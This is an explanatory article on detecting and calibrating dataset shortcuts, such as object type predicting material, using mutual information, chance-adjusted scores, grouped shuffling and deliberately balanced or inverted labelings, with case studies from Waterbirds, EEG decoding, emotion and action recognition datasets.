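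AMI treats all *labelings* with the right totals as equally likely, and most of these produce nearly even tables. Newman and colleagues object that people usually compare labelings they expect to be related, whose tables are far from even, so AMI subtracts the wrong amount. They instead treat all *tables* as equally likely, but this uses more bits than necessary to describe a very simple table. Even without the 40 exceptions, the wood-and-metal table would take 19 bits, although "chairs and tables are wood, pans and forks are metal" needs only four, one for each type. *Mutual information and the encoding of contingency tables* (2024) introduced a version of this correction that adapts to how uneven the table is, which Jerdee and colleagues use. It does not always beat the original correction, which is already optimal if all tables really are equally likely.

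The objection to AMI seems less serious for finding shortcuts than for scoring algorithms. Someone checking a dataset wants to know whether the labels are more closely related than they would be by chance, and shuffled labels represent chance directly. The choice may not matter much in practice either, since Jerdee and colleagues found fairly similar results with the two corrections in their tests on networks. Their Python package, *clustering-mi*, computes the plain, adjusted and reduced versions from two lists of labels or a contingency table, so it is easy to report more than one.

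### What to shuffle

So far, each photograph has counted as separate evidence. Suppose the 400 photographs show only 40 objects: ten chairs, ten tables, ten pans and ten forks, with ten pictures of each object. A wooden chair is wooden in all ten of its pictures, so the dataset contains only 40 independent observations of how material goes with object type. Shuffling the labels photograph by photograph is then the wrong comparison, because it would label the same chair wood in some pictures and metal in others, which couldn't happen in a real dataset of this kind.

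The right procedure shuffles 40 labels, one per object, and gives all ten pictures of an object the same label. The formula for the chance level then uses N = 40 instead of 400 and gives 0.054 bits instead of 0.0054. (The exact average is 0.058.) The chi-square cutoff also rises tenfold, from 0.014 to 0.14 bits.

Shuffling labels by object rather than by photograph can change whether an association looks like chance. Suppose seven of the ten chairs are wooden, along with six of the tables, four of the pans and three of the forks. The mutual information is 0.074 bits, whether we count photographs or objects. If we shuffle the labels by photograph, the probability of a score at least that high is less than one in ten million, but if we shuffle them by object, it is about one in three.

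The dependence remains in the photographs, and a model trained on them could exploit it. But the second comparison shows that there is little reason to expect it in another 40 objects from the same source. Shuffling by photograph would wrongly suggest that whoever chose the objects had favoured wooden chairs.

Labels should be shuffled between groups of images that were each labelled as a whole. For material labels, a group is all the images of one physical object. For a drawer filmed open and later closed, a group is a continuous stretch of video in which the drawer's state stays the same, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The exact formula for AMI treats every image as independent, so it also needs to account for these groups. If each object has the same number of pictures, the simplest way to do this is to count each object once in the contingency table.

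### Meaningless categories in brain recordings

Repeated objects can also inflate a trained model's accuracy. *Learning Exemplar Representations in Single-Trial EEG Category Decoding* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2024) demonstrated this with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Researchers show people pictures and train classifiers to tell from the recordings what kind of thing each person saw. The recordings are noisy, so researchers often show the same picture many times.

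In one widely used dataset, ten people each saw 72 pictures 72 times. The pictures fall into six categories, such as human faces and animal bodies. Kilgallen and colleagues replaced these with 12 meaningless "pseudocategories", each made up of one picture from every real category. A classifier that had learned only to recognize the real categories should therefore be right one time in 12, or 8.3%. The researchers then split the recordings so that every picture appeared in both the training and the test data.

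All six classifiers beat chance, with accuracies from 10.7% to 16.7%. They had learned the response to each individual picture and the label that went with it. In a second dataset, with five pseudocategories of 23 pictures each, accuracy ranged from 22.1% to 30.6%, where chance is 20%, so using more pictures per category did not remove the problem.

The pseudocategories are in effect labels shuffled by picture, with each pseudocategory given an equal share of every real category. Shuffling by recording would have hidden the effect, because two recordings of the same picture would often have had different labels. Recognising the picture would then no longer have helped, and accuracy should have dropped to chance.

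Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025) published a follow-up study of the first dataset, *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*. They trained 14 models and tested each one twice, once on new recordings of pictures from its training data and once on recordings of pictures it had not been trained on.

| Labels | Accuracy on pictures from training | Accuracy on new pictures | Chance |
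|---|---|---|---|
| 12 pseudocategories | 9.9% to 19.5% | 8.2% to 8.8% | 8.3% |
| 6 real categories | 25.5% to 51.3% | 24.1% to 43.3% | 16.7% |

On new pictures, the advantage on pseudocategories disappeared. The models still recognised the real categories, but their accuracy was 1.4 to 7.9 percentage points lower than on the usual test. The gap was larger for models that scored higher on the usual test. Of 19 papers that used the dataset, 18 had trained and tested on the same pictures.

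The score on meaningless labels shows that this kind of leak exists, but subtracting that score from the score on real labels doesn't correct for the leak. The model that gained most from repeated pictures gained 11.0 points on the meaningless labels and 7.9 on the real ones. Measuring how much the leak inflates the score on real labels requires testing on new pictures.

Kilgallen and colleagues compare the problem to that of a student who collects photographs of cats and dogs from friends. Each friend sends several pictures of the same pet, so a classifier can do well by recognising individual animals. The remedy in both cases is to keep all the pictures of one animal, or all the recordings of one picture, on the same side of the split between training and test data. For the 40 household objects, this means holding out whole objects. It would not remove the link between material and object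 type, though, because the new chairs would still mostly be wooden if the training chairs were.

### Fixed thresholds and adjusted rankings

DataEval, a Python library for checking datasets before training, includes a tool called Balance that computes mutual information between class labels and other factors, such as an image's location or time of day. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage* explains that Balance divides mutual information by the smaller of the two entropies when both label sets are categorical. By default, DataEval flags a class whose score with any factor exceeds 0.3, and a pair of factors whose score exceeds 0.5.

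The documentation warns that these scores are "not adjusted for chance" and can be too high in small datasets or for factors with many values. It advises caution with low nonzero scores. scikit-learn, the machine-learning library that Balance uses for part of the calculation, gives a similar warning about its own normalized score and suggests AMI as an alternative.

Chance can also produce high scores, so the warning about low scores doesn't go far enough. With two balanced classes and 400 images, shuffled labels average 0.50 on Balance's scale when each object type has two images, and 0.31 when each has three. A threshold of 0.3 would flag most of these datasets, although their labels are unrelated. It would also pass a dataset with four large object types in which guessing the material from the type is right 80% of the time, because that gives a score of only 0.28. No fixed threshold can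 work for both datasets. Shuffling the labels shows how high a score chance can produce, and reporting the accuracy of the guess reveals a shortcut that the threshold would miss.

An example in an older version of the DataEval documentation runs Balance on 100 rows of randomly generated data about doctors, artists and teachers, and the tool flags two associations: artists with age (0.30) and doctors with income (0.47). If the columns are independent, simple counting should give about 0.02 for each, so chance alone is unlikely to explain scores this high. The estimation method is a more likely cause. Balance uses a different method for factors it treats as continuous, and the class label scored only 0.89 against itself, where a properly normalized score would be 1. (The DataEval documentation now gives this value as always 1.) A permutation test can also help with estimation problems like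 this, because it puts the shuffled labels through the same estimator as the real ones.

DataEval also has an experimental tool, Parity, that does take chance into account. It measures association with a different statistic, Cramér's V, corrected for small samples, and flags a factor only if the association is strong (above 0.3) and statistically significant. It tests significance with the G statistic and is meant for data with at least five images in every cell, so it isn't suited to label sets with hundreds of rare object types.

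Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) also corrected for chance when looking for shortcuts outside images. In *Bias in the Shadows*, they studied programs that classify encrypted network traffic, for example by the app that produced it. Each data packet has dozens of fields that could give the answer away, such as addresses, port numbers and timestamps. They point out that plain mutual information tends to overestimate dependence for fields with many possible values and is also sensitive to unequal class sizes, so they ranked the fields in 19 public datasets by AMI and had people inspect those at the top.

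Addresses and ports ranked near the top in all three kinds of task the researchers studied. To see whether classifiers relied on these fields, the researchers set them to zero in six datasets and retested a neural network and a decision tree. Accuracy fell in all 12 cases, by 0.8 to 10.9 percentage points. Removing other suspicious fields, such as timestamps and checksums, had mixed effects and sometimes improved accuracy. So a high AMI was a useful reason to investigate a field, but it did not show that a classifier depended on it.

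Wang and colleagues computed AMI packet by packet, which raises the same problem as ten photographs of one chair. All packets in a connection share a class label and a pair of addresses and ports, so shuffling individual packets makes the chance level too low and probably inflates the scores of the address and port fields. But they also used the larger of the two entropies as the upper limit, which lowers the scores of fields with many values. It is hard to tell which effect is stronger. Shuffling the labels by connection would remove the first effect. Until that is done, the masking experiment is better evidence than the ranking.

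## Calibrating against labels made independent or dependent by design

Shuffling shows how much mutual information chance can produce, but it also makes about half of the labels false, since a wooden chair is as likely to be labelled "metal" as "wood". A model's failure on shuffled labels therefore doesn't show whether the photographs reveal the material. Testing that requires correct material labels that are independent of object type.

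### Independent labels

An *independent labeling* gives every object type the same mix of task labels by design. If someone photographed 50 wooden and 50 metal versions of each object type (chairs, tables, pans and forks), the mutual information between material and object type would be exactly 0, compared with an average of 0.005 bits for shuffled labelings.

The gap is much larger when there are many small types. With 200 object types and two photographs of each, shuffled labels have an average mutual information of 0.50 bits, but a dataset designed with one wooden and one metal example of each type has 0. Adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for the average shuffle, is (0 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = −1 for the designed dataset. A strongly negative adjusted score suggests that someone balanced the labels on purpose.

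Balanced labels can still be meaningless, like the pseudocategories in the EEG experiments. Labels that are both balanced and true allow a more useful test. Consider again the model that recognises only objects and the one that recognises surfaces with 90% accuracy:

| Labels on the test photographs | Object-based model | Surface-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded (90% usual material) | 90% | 90% |
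| Shuffled | 50% | 50% |
| Independent and true | 50% | 90% |

Only the independent labels distinguish the two models. If any model scores well above 50% on them, the photographs must contain some cue other than object type that predicts the label. That cue might be the material, but it might also be something else, such as the background. A score of 50% is harder to interpret, because the photographs might not show the material clearly enough, or the model might be bad at recognising it.

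Comparing models trained on confounded, shuffled and independent labelings of the same images would be useful. The closest published comparison seems to be *Task Discovery* (2022), which scores a labeling by how consistently networks trained on it label unseen images. The score distinguishes human-chosen labels from random ones. But a confounded labeling should also score well, because networks that learn the same shortcut will label unseen images alike, so the comparison with the independent labeling matters most here.

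### What independence costs

Few collections of photographs are balanced. *Subsampling* balances a collection by discarding photographs from the larger cells. The smallest of the 8 cells in the running example hold 10 photographs each, so subsampling every cell to that size leaves 8 × 10 = 80 of the 400 photographs.

*Reweighting* keeps all 400 but makes the rare ones count for more. To give every cell a total weight of 50, each photograph in a large cell gets a weight of 50/90 = 0.556, and each exception gets 50/10 = 5. A metal chair then counts nine times as much as a wooden one. This makes averages noisier, and the effective sample size measures how much:

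n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 400² / (360 × 0.556² + 40 × 5²) = 144.

A weighted average over the 400 photographs is about as noisy as an ordinary average over 144, which is better than an average over 80. But neither method adds photographs of metal chairs. There are still only ten, so a single mistake changes the accuracy on metal chairs by ten percentage points.

Labels can be independent even when the cells are unequal, so someone could keep more photographs by making every type 90% wood. The chairs and tables already have that mix. Adding nine wooden pans, one metal pan, nine wooden forks and one metal fork gives 220 photographs with a mutual information of 0. But only 22 of them show metal, and always guessing "wood" is right 90% of the time. The rare cells limit what anyone can learn from a balanced dataset, so the total number of photographs is a poor guide to its usefulness.

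The remaining option is to take more photographs. A developer could take 40 for each of the four rare cells and use these 160 to replace 160 photographs from the common cells, giving a balanced set of 400.

### A scale of known dependence

Designers can also choose how dependent the labels are. Suppose a share q of each object type has its usual material, with two equally common materials overall. Mutual information is then

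I(Y;A) = 1 − H(q),

where H(q) is the entropy of a split of q to 1 − q.

For 400 photographs split evenly among the four types, this gives the following scale, along with the cost of balancing each dataset afterwards:

| Share with the usual material (q) | Mutual information (bits) | Photographs left after subsampling | Effective sample size after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 400 | 400 |
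| 70% | 0.12 | 240 | 336 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 160 | 256 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 80 | 144 |
| 95% | 0.71 | 40 | 76 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The object-based rule guesses each object's usual material and is right with probability q, so the first column is also its accuracy. Mutual information is far from linear in q. Going from 50% to 70% adds 0.12 bits, while going from 95% to 100% adds 0.29. At 100% there are no exceptions to keep or give more weight, so only new photographs can weaken the link between object and material.

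The scale makes a measured value easier to judge. One could also build a training set at each level of the scale, train the same kind of model on each, and test every model on independent labels to see at what level the models start relying on the object.

### Waterbirds

The best-known dataset with a designed dependence is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land. They aimed to put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land in the training set, but divided each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds in the test set. They note that they could balance the test set this way only because they made the images themselves.

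*Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the counts:

| Set | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 |
| Validation | 467 | 466 | 133 | 133 |
| Test | 2,255 | 2,255 | 642 | 642 |

In the training set, the entropy of the bird label is 0.782 bits, which falls to 0.243 bits once the background is known, so the mutual information is 0.538 bits. Shuffling the labels would give about 0.00015 bits on average, because there are 4,795 images and only four combinations of bird label and background. The mutual information is exactly 0 in the test set and about a ten-millionth of a bit in the validation set, where one combination has an extra image.

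In the training set, guessing the bird from the background is right 95% of the time, but the mutual information in bits is close to the scale's 90% row. This is because 77% of the birds are landbirds, which leaves less than 1 bit of uncertainty to remove. Dividing by H(Y) corrects for this and shows that background removes 69% of the uncertainty, close to the 71% in the scale's 95% row.

The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained seems to have learned the shortcut first. After one pass through the training images, its average accuracy, weighted to match the training set's proportions, was 93.8%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four cells was only 6.7%. A rule that used only the background would score 95% on average and 0% on the worst cell. When the network had trained long enough to fit nearly every training image, its worst-cell accuracy had risen to 60.0%, so it had learned something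 about birds, but its average had risen only to 97.3%.

Balancing this training set by subsampling leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images, less than 5% of the original. Reweighting the cells equally gives an effective sample size of about 650. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried both in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Worst-cell accuracy was 89.1% with subsampling and 87.6% with reweighting, compared with 85.5% for ordinary training. The network had already been trained on a large general collection of photographs, which may explain why it did so well with only 224 images. They also found that reweighting needs more care about when to stop training, because in a small simulated example the reweighted model got worse on the rare cells if training went on too long.

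Their 85.5% for ordinary training is far above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported. This is probably because Idrissi and colleagues chose each method's settings and stopping point by its worst-cell accuracy on the validation set, which requires background labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-cell accuracy fell by an average of 15.6 percentage points across four datasets for ordinary training and 10.4 for subsampling. They conclude that attribute labels matter more for choosing between models than for training them. So a developer who can label the attribute in only some of the images should probably start with the validation set.

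Researchers still use Waterbirds. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes an automated shortcut search whose strongest signals on this dataset came from concepts such as sea, harbor and forest.

### The same dependence, reversed

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) studied three tasks, each with one confounder, and used three kinds of test set. The first task was to tell low digits from high ones, with handwriting thickness as the confounder. The second was to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the confounder. The third was to find deposits called drusen in retinal scans, with an artificial noise pattern as the confounder. In each training set, the task and confounder labels matched in 95% of the images, and each label was split about evenly, which gives 0.71 bits of mutual information.

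They tested the models on the original test sets, on balanced sets with no dependence, and on inverted sets in which 95% of the images had the combinations that were rare in training. The inverted sets have 0.71 bits of mutual information, the same as the training sets. This is because mutual information measures how well one label predicts the other, and a rule that is wrong 95% of the time can be reversed to be right 95% of the time. A trained model can't reverse its rule, so a shortcut that is right for 95% of the training images is right for only 5% of the inverted ones. Since two datasets with the same mutual information can pair the labels in opposite ways, anyone comparing training data with data from real use needs to compare the contingency tables too.

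The scores below show how often a model ranked a random positive image above a random negative one, where chance is 50%. "Rebalanced" means the researchers repeated images from the rare cells during training.

| Task | Ordinary, balanced test | Ordinary, inverted test | Rebalanced, balanced test | Rebalanced, inverted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95% | 88% | 97% | 97% |
| Chest X-rays | 79% | 46% | 88% | 84% |
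| Retinal scans | 92% | 74% | 96% | 90% |

Although all three training sets had the same mutual information, models trained the ordinary way lost 7 points between the balanced and inverted tests on digits and 33 points on chest X-rays. The amount of dependence limits how much a shortcut can help in training, but how much a model relies on it varies with the images and the task. The fluid in the X-rays was the hardest of the three main targets to recognise, which may have made the model rely more on the patient's sex instead.

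Müller and Berens also varied the dependence between the labels. They measured how much various remedies improved on ordinary training in the inverted test, which indirectly indicates how much harm the shortcut was doing. On digits, the remedies made little difference until more than 85% of the labels matched (0.39 bits). On retinal scans, improvements appeared at around 90% to 93% (0.53 to 0.63 bits). On chest X-rays, several remedies already helped at 70% to 85% (0.12 to 0.39 bits), so a cutoff chosen from the digits would have missed a problem there.

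Rebalancing removes the reward for using the confounder, but a network may still represent it. The researchers tried to predict the confounder from the part of each network reserved for the main task, where 50% accuracy would mean no trace remained. After rebalancing, they could still predict it with 84% accuracy for handwriting, 67% for patient sex and 80% for the noise pattern. Adding a penalty on statistical dependence between the two parts of the network to rebalancing reduced these accuracies to 52–55%. The combination also scored 98% on the inverted retinal scans, compared with 90% for rebalancing alone, but gained only one point on the inverted X-rays.

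### Filling every cell

Computer graphics can provide combinations that photographers would struggle to find. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) studied whether the image representations of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text, record which colour belongs to which object.

PUG:SPAR, an existing set of computer-generated images, was unsuitable because a classifier could identify an animal's colour or texture without linking it to the animal. In the usable part, each image shows two animals, either one blue and one red, or one with a grass texture and one with a stone texture. The animal on the left is always blue or grass, and the one on the right is always red or stone. With four equally common surfaces (blue, red, grass and stone), there are 2 bits of uncertainty about an animal's surface. Its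 position removes one bit, and knowing which pair of surfaces the image contains removes the other. A classifier could therefore answer "what colour is the lion?" by detecting that the image contains blue and red and that the lion is on the left.

The researchers made a new dataset, PUG:SPARE, with 12 animals, eight colours, four backgrounds and three arrangements in depth. They generated every combination in which the two animals and their colours differ, with each animal on either side, for a total of 88,704 images. Position now has no mutual information with colour. The two animals' colours are still slightly dependent because they are never the same. Knowing one animal's colour rules out one of the eight possibilities for the other. This provides log₂ 8 − log₂ 7 = 0.19 bits of information and raises the accuracy of a guess from 12.5% to 14.3%.

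When tested on new combinations of animals and colours, simple classifiers trained on CLIP's image representations predicted an animal's colour with 99% accuracy on PUG:SPAR and 95% on PUG:SPARE. The position shortcut could have produced the PUG:SPAR result but not the PUG:SPARE result, so the PUG:SPARE result is much better evidence that CLIP represents which animal has which colour. The four-point difference doesn't measure how much the shortcut helped, because PUG:SPARE also has twice as many possible answers.

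The same approach works for text. To train a classifier to tell formal from casual writing, one can write a formal and a casual passage about each topic on a list. Topic then carries no information about the class, although length still may if the formal passages are longer.

### Other attributes after balancing

Balancing one attribute can make another more informative. Suppose the 20 metal chairs and tables in the running example are garden furniture photographed outdoors, and every other photograph was taken indoors. In the full dataset, the background has 0.05 bits of mutual information with the material, and guessing the material from the background is right 55% of the time. Subsampling to 80 photographs removes the mutual information between object type and material, but it leaves 20 of the 40 metal objects outdoors and all 40 wooden ones indoors. The background now has 0.31 bits of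 mutual information with the material, and guesses based on it are right 75% of the time. Anyone who balances a dataset should therefore recompute mutual information for every labelled attribute.

More generally, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) show in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that balancing data often does not have the same effect as removing only the unwanted dependence from the causal relationships behind a task. Balancing can also interfere with other remedies. They recommend working out those causal relationships before balancing the data.

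*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies how models represent whether a request about a photograph is safe. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food but harmful if the food is spoiled. In one benchmark, each of the 578 photographs appeared with several requests, but all requests about the same photograph had the same label, so recognising the photograph was enough to predict it. To remove this shortcut, the researchers took 198 photographs from another benchmark and paired each with one harmless and one harmful request. The identity of the photograph then had no mutual information with the label. But the wording of the requests was also a shortcut. A classifier that saw a plain gray image instead of the photograph still ranked a random harmful request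 above a random harmless one 96% of the time.

Their next design combined a safe and a hazardous scene with two kinds of request, one to describe the scene and one about taking some action, giving groups of four. Only the request about action in the hazardous scene counts as unsafe. The scene and the kind of request each have 0.31 bits of mutual information with the label, out of a possible 0.81, so neither is independent of it. Yet a rule that uses only one of them can identify the unsafe combination in at most half of the groups. Classifiers trained on the internal states of two models, which had processed the photograph and request together, identified it in 96% and 93% of groups. When the researchers processed the photograph and request separately and gave a classifier both results, it still identified the unsafe combination in 93% and 86%. The design therefore ruled out shortcuts that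 use the scene or the wording alone, but most of the classifiers' success didn't depend on the models combining the two.

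## Object-type confounds found in published datasets

The designers of Waterbirds chose how strongly the background would predict the bird. In most datasets nobody makes that choice. Researchers have examined links between objects and task labels in at least four kinds of task, using different measures:

| Task | Task label | Object label | Evidence of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Seven materials | 67 object categories | Every object category has only one material |
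| Emotions | One emotion, or any other | Object or scene, named by a network | Conditional entropy within each category |
| Actions | Verb | Object | Share of possible pairs that occur, and the pairs that models wrongly predict |
| Questions about pictures | Answer | Object most associated with the answer | Pointwise mutual information |

None of the four main studies reported what its measure would give for shuffled labels, but in some cases the published counts are enough to estimate this roughly.

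### Materials

Recognising an object gives some information about its material, since coffee mugs tend to be ceramic and chairs wooden. But Sharan, Liu and colleagues (2013) point out in *Recognizing Materials Using Perceptually Inspired Features* that the relationship is not one-to-one, especially for man-made objects. A vehicle can be metal, plastic or wood, and scarves and pillows can both be fabric.

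One study tested how well people recognise materials when a photograph shows mostly the object's shape or mostly its surface. People recruited online were asked to name the material in 1,000 photographs, 100 for each of ten materials. One version of the photographs smoothed away most of the colour and surface detail but kept the strong edges. Two others rearranged small patches of the surface, which preserved the texture but made the object hard to identify.

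| Version of the photographs | Accuracy (chance is 10%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 84.9% |
| Mostly edges | 65.3% |
| Scrambled, larger patches | 46.9% |
| Scrambled, smaller patches | 38.7% |

People did better with the edges than with the scrambled surfaces, which Sharan and colleagues interpret as evidence of a strong correlation between objects and materials. However, some edges, such as the creases in crumpled paper, may show the material directly.

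Computing mutual information between object and material would require object labels for these photographs, but people's guesses give a lower limit on how much the edges reveal about the material. By Fano's inequality, guesses that are right 65.3% of the time among ten equally common materials must share at least 1.29 bits with the true material, out of a possible 3.32.

In *Toward Robust Material Recognition for Everyday Objects* (2011), Hu, Bo and Ren built a dataset labelled by both object and material. They took about 7,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted by object, with around ten object categories for each of seven materials. They chose only categories with a single material, so object type determines material, and the mutual information between the two label sets is at its maximum of log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits.

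Shuffling the material labels among individual photographs would give only about 0.04 bits of mutual information. But Hu and colleagues assigned materials to whole categories, and shuffling the materials among categories would always give 2.81 bits, because each category would still have one material. Using only single-material objects produces the maximum score, whichever materials they have.

One study trained material classifiers on 50 photographs from each object category and tested them on another 50 from each. It also trained classifiers on half of the categories and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was much lower on the new categories. Colour features also outperformed shape features on these categories, which makes sense if shape had been helping mainly by identifying the object.

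However, new categories bring new surfaces as well as new shapes. A classifier that learned what curtain fabric looks like might fail on rugs even if it never used the shape of a curtain. Distinguishing reliance on shape from reliance on surface would require objects that come in several materials, and Hu and colleagues left that test for future work.

Using different object categories for training and testing does not make the object and material labels independent. The two sets of labels still share 2.81 bits of mutual information within each half of this dataset. The split does make the test harder for a model that relies on object identity, because the model has never learned which material goes with the new objects.

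Hu and colleagues also gave the material classifier the output of an object classifier, on the split where training and testing use the same categories. This improved accuracy by about 10%, but giving the object classifier the output of a material classifier hardly helped. The mutual information of 2.81 bits is the same in both directions, but it is all of the uncertainty about the material and less than half of the 6.07 bits of uncertainty about the object.

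A more recent dataset leaves most of the object out of the picture. *Hierarchical Material Recognition from Local Appearance* (Beveridge and Nayar, 2025) describes about 7,200 samples of 57 materials. Each sample has a close-up, taken with a phone from as near as its camera could focus (about 15 cm), and a separate wide-angle picture of the surroundings. The model learns from the close-ups, which hide the outline of a chair, although a weave found only in carpets would still reveal that the object is a carpet.

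Someone could label the objects in the wide-angle pictures and compute the mutual information between object type and material, but the result would need correcting for chance. With 100 object types, there would be 5,700 possible object-material pairs for only 7,200 samples, so even shuffled labels would average more than half a bit of mutual information.

### Emotions

Panda and colleagues measured how often objects and scenes occur on only one side of an emotion label, such as "sad" versus "not sad", after their network wrongly classified an abandoned theme park as a happy scene. They studied Deep Emotion, the dataset that contained the theme parks, and Emotion-6, a set of 8,350 images they collected themselves. They used one network to identify the object in each image and another to identify the scene. For each of the most common categories, they then computed the conditional entropy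 of the emotion label, which is zero if every image in the category is on the same side.

For sadness, about 30% of object categories had zero entropy. Balloons, candy stores and parachutes, for example, never appeared in the sad images. The paper does not name the dataset for the 30% figure, but it is probably Deep Emotion, because the paper later calls Emotion-6 less biased. For anger, about 55% of scene categories had zero entropy in Deep Emotion, compared with about 20% in Emotion-6.

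Chance can produce one-sided categories too, especially when a category has few images or the emotion is rare. *EmoSet* gives the number of images per emotion for a dataset called FI, which appears to be Deep Emotion under another name. Anger accounts for 5.4% of its images and sadness for 12.5%. In Emotion-6, anger accounts for 19.2%. If a share p of all images have the emotion, random labels will put all n images of a category on one side with a probability of about (1 − p)ⁿ + pⁿ:

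| Images in the category | Anger, Deep Emotion | Sadness, Deep Emotion | Anger, Emotion-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76% | 51% | 34% |
| 10 | 57% | 26% | 12% |
| 20 | 33% | 7% | 1% |
| 50 | 6% | 0.1% | less than 0.1% |

Deep Emotion has an average of 64 images for each of the 365 scene types the network could name, and the researchers used the most common types. Chance alone could account for both the 55% and the 30% if most categories had about ten images, but it probably doesn't with categories this large.

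For a rough estimate, suppose the second most common category has half as many images as the first, the third has a third as many, and so on. If the labels were shuffled, about 15% of the 200 most common scene types would be one-sided for anger in Deep Emotion and 9% in Emotion-6. The figure for objects and sadness in Deep Emotion would be about 3%. So chance probably explains only a small part of the Deep Emotion results but perhaps nearly half of the 20% in Emotion-6. Shuffling the real labels and counting again would give a more accurate estimate.

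By these estimates, anger is more than three times as common in Emotion-6 as in the other dataset, so a scene there is less likely to have no angry images by chance. Some of the gap between 55% and 20% therefore comes from the number of angry images rather than the variety of scenes.

Zero entropy also doesn't distinguish scene types that appear only in angry images from those that never appear in them. In Deep Emotion, the first kind gives 4.2 bits of information about whether an image is angry, while the second gives only 0.08 bits because about 95% of all images aren't angry. Most zero-entropy scene types are probably of the second kind, so mutual information between scene and anger could be modest even if 55% of scene types have zero entropy.

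The object labels are also a network's predictions. If the network tends to misclassify dark or blurred images, and those images are more often labeled sad, its errors will be associated with sadness even if the real objects are not.

Panda and colleagues trained a classifier to detect sad images in Deep Emotion, then replaced the non-sad images in the test set with ones from other datasets. Accuracy fell from 81.9% to 61.4%. They repeated the test with WEBEmo, their own collection of about 268,000 stock photographs labelled with the search terms that found them, and accuracy barely changed (89.9% and 90.6%).

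WEBEmo also had fewer low-entropy categories. For sadness, less than 10% of its object categories had an entropy of 0.6 or below. But WEBEmo is about 12 times as large as Deep Emotion, and categories with more images are less likely to be one-sided by chance. The stable accuracy is therefore better evidence of improvement than the entropies.

The researchers also built a test collection, UnBiasedEmo, in which the same objects and scenes appear with different emotions. They found only 3,045 suitable images among about 60,000 candidates. On this collection, a classifier recognised six emotions with 74.3% accuracy using features from a network trained on WEBEmo, 68.9% using features from one trained on Deep Emotion, and 64.2% using features from one trained only to recognise objects. The object-recognition features may have done this well because they also record colour and lighting, or because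 an object can appear with several emotions but more often with one of them.

*EmoSet* treats the same kind of association as useful. It identifies the object class most characteristic of each emotion, using a score that rises when the object occurs with that emotion and falls when the object is common throughout the dataset. The scores of the top object classes averaged 0.86. The paper concludes that objects are relevant to emotion and that people would expect these associations.

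A cemetery is real evidence of sadness, but a model that relies on it will misclassify a cheerful photograph taken in one. The score of 0.86 describes only the best of 600 object classes for each emotion, so it doesn't measure how much a model could gain from objects overall. Mutual information over all the classes would be more useful. EmoSet is large enough to measure it well, since with one object class per image, shuffled labels would give only about 0.03 bits on average.

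EmoSet's collection method may have strengthened the association. The researchers used 810 emotion words to search for images and kept those on which more than seven out of ten annotators agreed. A sad image of an amusement park is harder to find this way than a happy one, and more likely to divide the annotators.

A standard network trained on EmoSet recognised eight emotions with 74.0% accuracy on EmoSet's own test images but 55.7% on FI. A network trained on FI had 67.5% accuracy on FI and 54.0% on EmoSet. Differences in the objects shown could partly explain these drops, but so could differences in annotators and image sources.

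### Actions

The two video datasets that Ahn and colleagues studied contain 12.8% and 7.5% of their possible verb-object pairs. In the second, which shows people in kitchens, the average object appears with about five of the 81 verbs in the training clips. But coverage doesn't measure dependence, because rare verbs and rare objects would seldom appear together even if the labels were independent. The researchers also removed pairs with five or fewer clips when they assembled the kitchen dataset.

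The paper also reports how often particular verbs and objects occur together. In the first dataset, which shows people handling everyday objects, someone opens something in 36.8% of the training clips with drawers. In the kitchen videos, someone takes a lid in 45.4% of the clips with lids.

The researchers tested an existing model on pairs missing from its training data, such as closing a drawer. It got 60 of the 87 clips of drawers closing wrong, and in 31 of these it predicted "opening". (The paper's text gives this share as 36%, apparently by confusing it with the 36.8% above.)

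Some errors don't fit a simple lookup from object to verb. The model often misclassified unfolding paper as folding it (80 of 140 errors), whereas a model that used only the object would have predicted tearing it slightly, the most common verb for paper in training. The model seems to have detected the folding motion but not its direction. In the kitchen videos, it misclassified all 143 clips of someone washing a sink, and in more than half of them it predicted the right verb with the wrong object.

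As a summary measure, Ahn and colleagues calculated how often the model's wrong predictions on new pairs were pairs from the training set. On the first dataset, this share rose from 53% to 63% during training. Wrong answers chosen at random would be training pairs less than 13% of the time. The rise during training is more informative than the share itself because this random baseline is too low. Many of the other pairs, such as peeling a drawer, make no sense, so even a model without a shortcut should rarely predict them.

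The proposed remedy, RCORE, has two parts. The first creates examples of missing pairs by blending a still image of another object into the moving part of a clip. It also penalises the model for preferring common training pairs to the new one. The second part makes the model use the order of the frames. It pushes apart the model's representations of a clip played forwards and backwards, and discourages confident verb predictions when the frames are in random order.

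The table compares RCORE with the existing method, both using the same underlying image network. "Training pairs" means new clips of verb-object pairs that appeared in training.

| Dataset and method | Verb, training pairs | Verb, new pairs | Object, training pairs | Object, new pairs | Both right, training pairs | Both right, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, existing | 63.6% | 54.4% | 67.7% | 56.1% | 46.3% | 30.1% |
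| Everyday objects, RCORE | 65.7% | 59.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 45.0% | 33.9% |
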